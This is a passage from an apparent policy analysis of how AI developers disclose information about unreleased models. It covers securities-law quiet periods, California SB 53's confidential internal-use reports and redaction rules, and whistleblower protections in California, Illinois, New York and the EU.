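The accord could bring in auditors before Illinois requires them, including at companies that might otherwise have refused, but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. In a post that thezvi reproduces, Sam Altman described it as an agreement to establish standards and best practices for safety. Outsiders would learn about internal models only if those standards allowed auditors to publish their findings.

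### How securities law encourages and discourages disclosure

American law also requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe its business and the main risks to investors before the sale, then to file regular reports. A fact is *material* if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company doesn't have to publish every material fact immediately, but it must include certain facts in its filings and must not mislead investors by leaving out others.

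These duties can lead companies to disclose information about unreleased systems. Anthropic, for example, warned prospective investors that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. thezvi also quotes a statement in Anthropic's share-sale documents that the company's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Someone who had read only Dario Amodei's essay might have assumed that Anthropic was planning to slow down.

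But a share offering also gives a company a reason to say less. Regulators may treat publicity around the sale as an improper attempt to sell shares, so lawyers usually advise companies to avoid new claims about their business. However, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if the registration statement, the main document filed for the sale, left out a material fact that it should have included.

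thezvi, who suggested that these rules might have kept Anthropic from publishing its log-perplexity figures, admitted that he didn't know how serious the legal risk was. The explanation is plausible for a delay of a few weeks, though the law doesn't impose complete silence. A company can generally continue to publish the kind of factual information it normally publishes. Quiet periods after a sale traditionally last 25 days, which would put the start of Anthropic's at about 19 November. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, and a few days later a company spokesperson answered questions from Axios about unreleased models.

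Publishing a mathematical proof raises fewer legal concerns than publishing a new measure of progress that investors could use to value the company. Microsoft published its log-perplexity, but it had long been listed and wasn't going public, so its example doesn't show whether a company in a quiet period could do the same. Still, the quiet period can't explain why Anthropic kept such figures private before it planned to sell shares.

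### The case for confidential reports

The California Legislature said it kept reports on incidents and internal use out of the state's public records because the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or make it harder to respond to an incident. For example, a report might describe a security weakness that a lab hasn't yet fixed. Companies may also tell officials more if they know that competitors won't read the reports.

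Safety was only one reason for the secrecy. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made assessments of internal use public, and Transformer reports that companies fiercely opposed this. Lawmakers dropped the requirement during the negotiations that followed.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose recommendations the bill was meant to carry out, points out that the outsiders who often notice harm first can't examine reports that only officials can read, which is a reason to publish more. The Legislature accepted in the bill's findings that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust".

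SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they must publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Lawmakers could have applied the same rule to the summaries of internal use. The public would then at least have known when a company had assessed its internal models and what kind of information it was withholding.

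California will publish anonymised information about incidents each year from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Because so few companies are involved, officials may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

### Whistleblower protection

Employees may be the only people who know that a confidential summary is incomplete. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to prove it.

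Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no such responsibility might not qualify, and lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. Other employees can still report lawbreaking under California's general whistleblower law, but that may not help if the danger they noticed breaks no law.

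Illinois has similar rules for safety staff but gives other employees more protection. Its general whistleblower law already protects any employee who tells a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and SB 315 adds protection for reports of violations of the new AI law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on other laws. Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to reports of violations of the Act.

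SB 53's list of protected recipients leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. Two of the employees OpenAI fired in October 2026 believed they were fired for how they communicated with evaluators. Even if they were right, SB 53's new protections might not cover those conversations, although other employment laws could. To be sure of protection under SB 53, an employee would have to take the same information to the attorney general, whose office can publish only anonymised, combined information about such reports.
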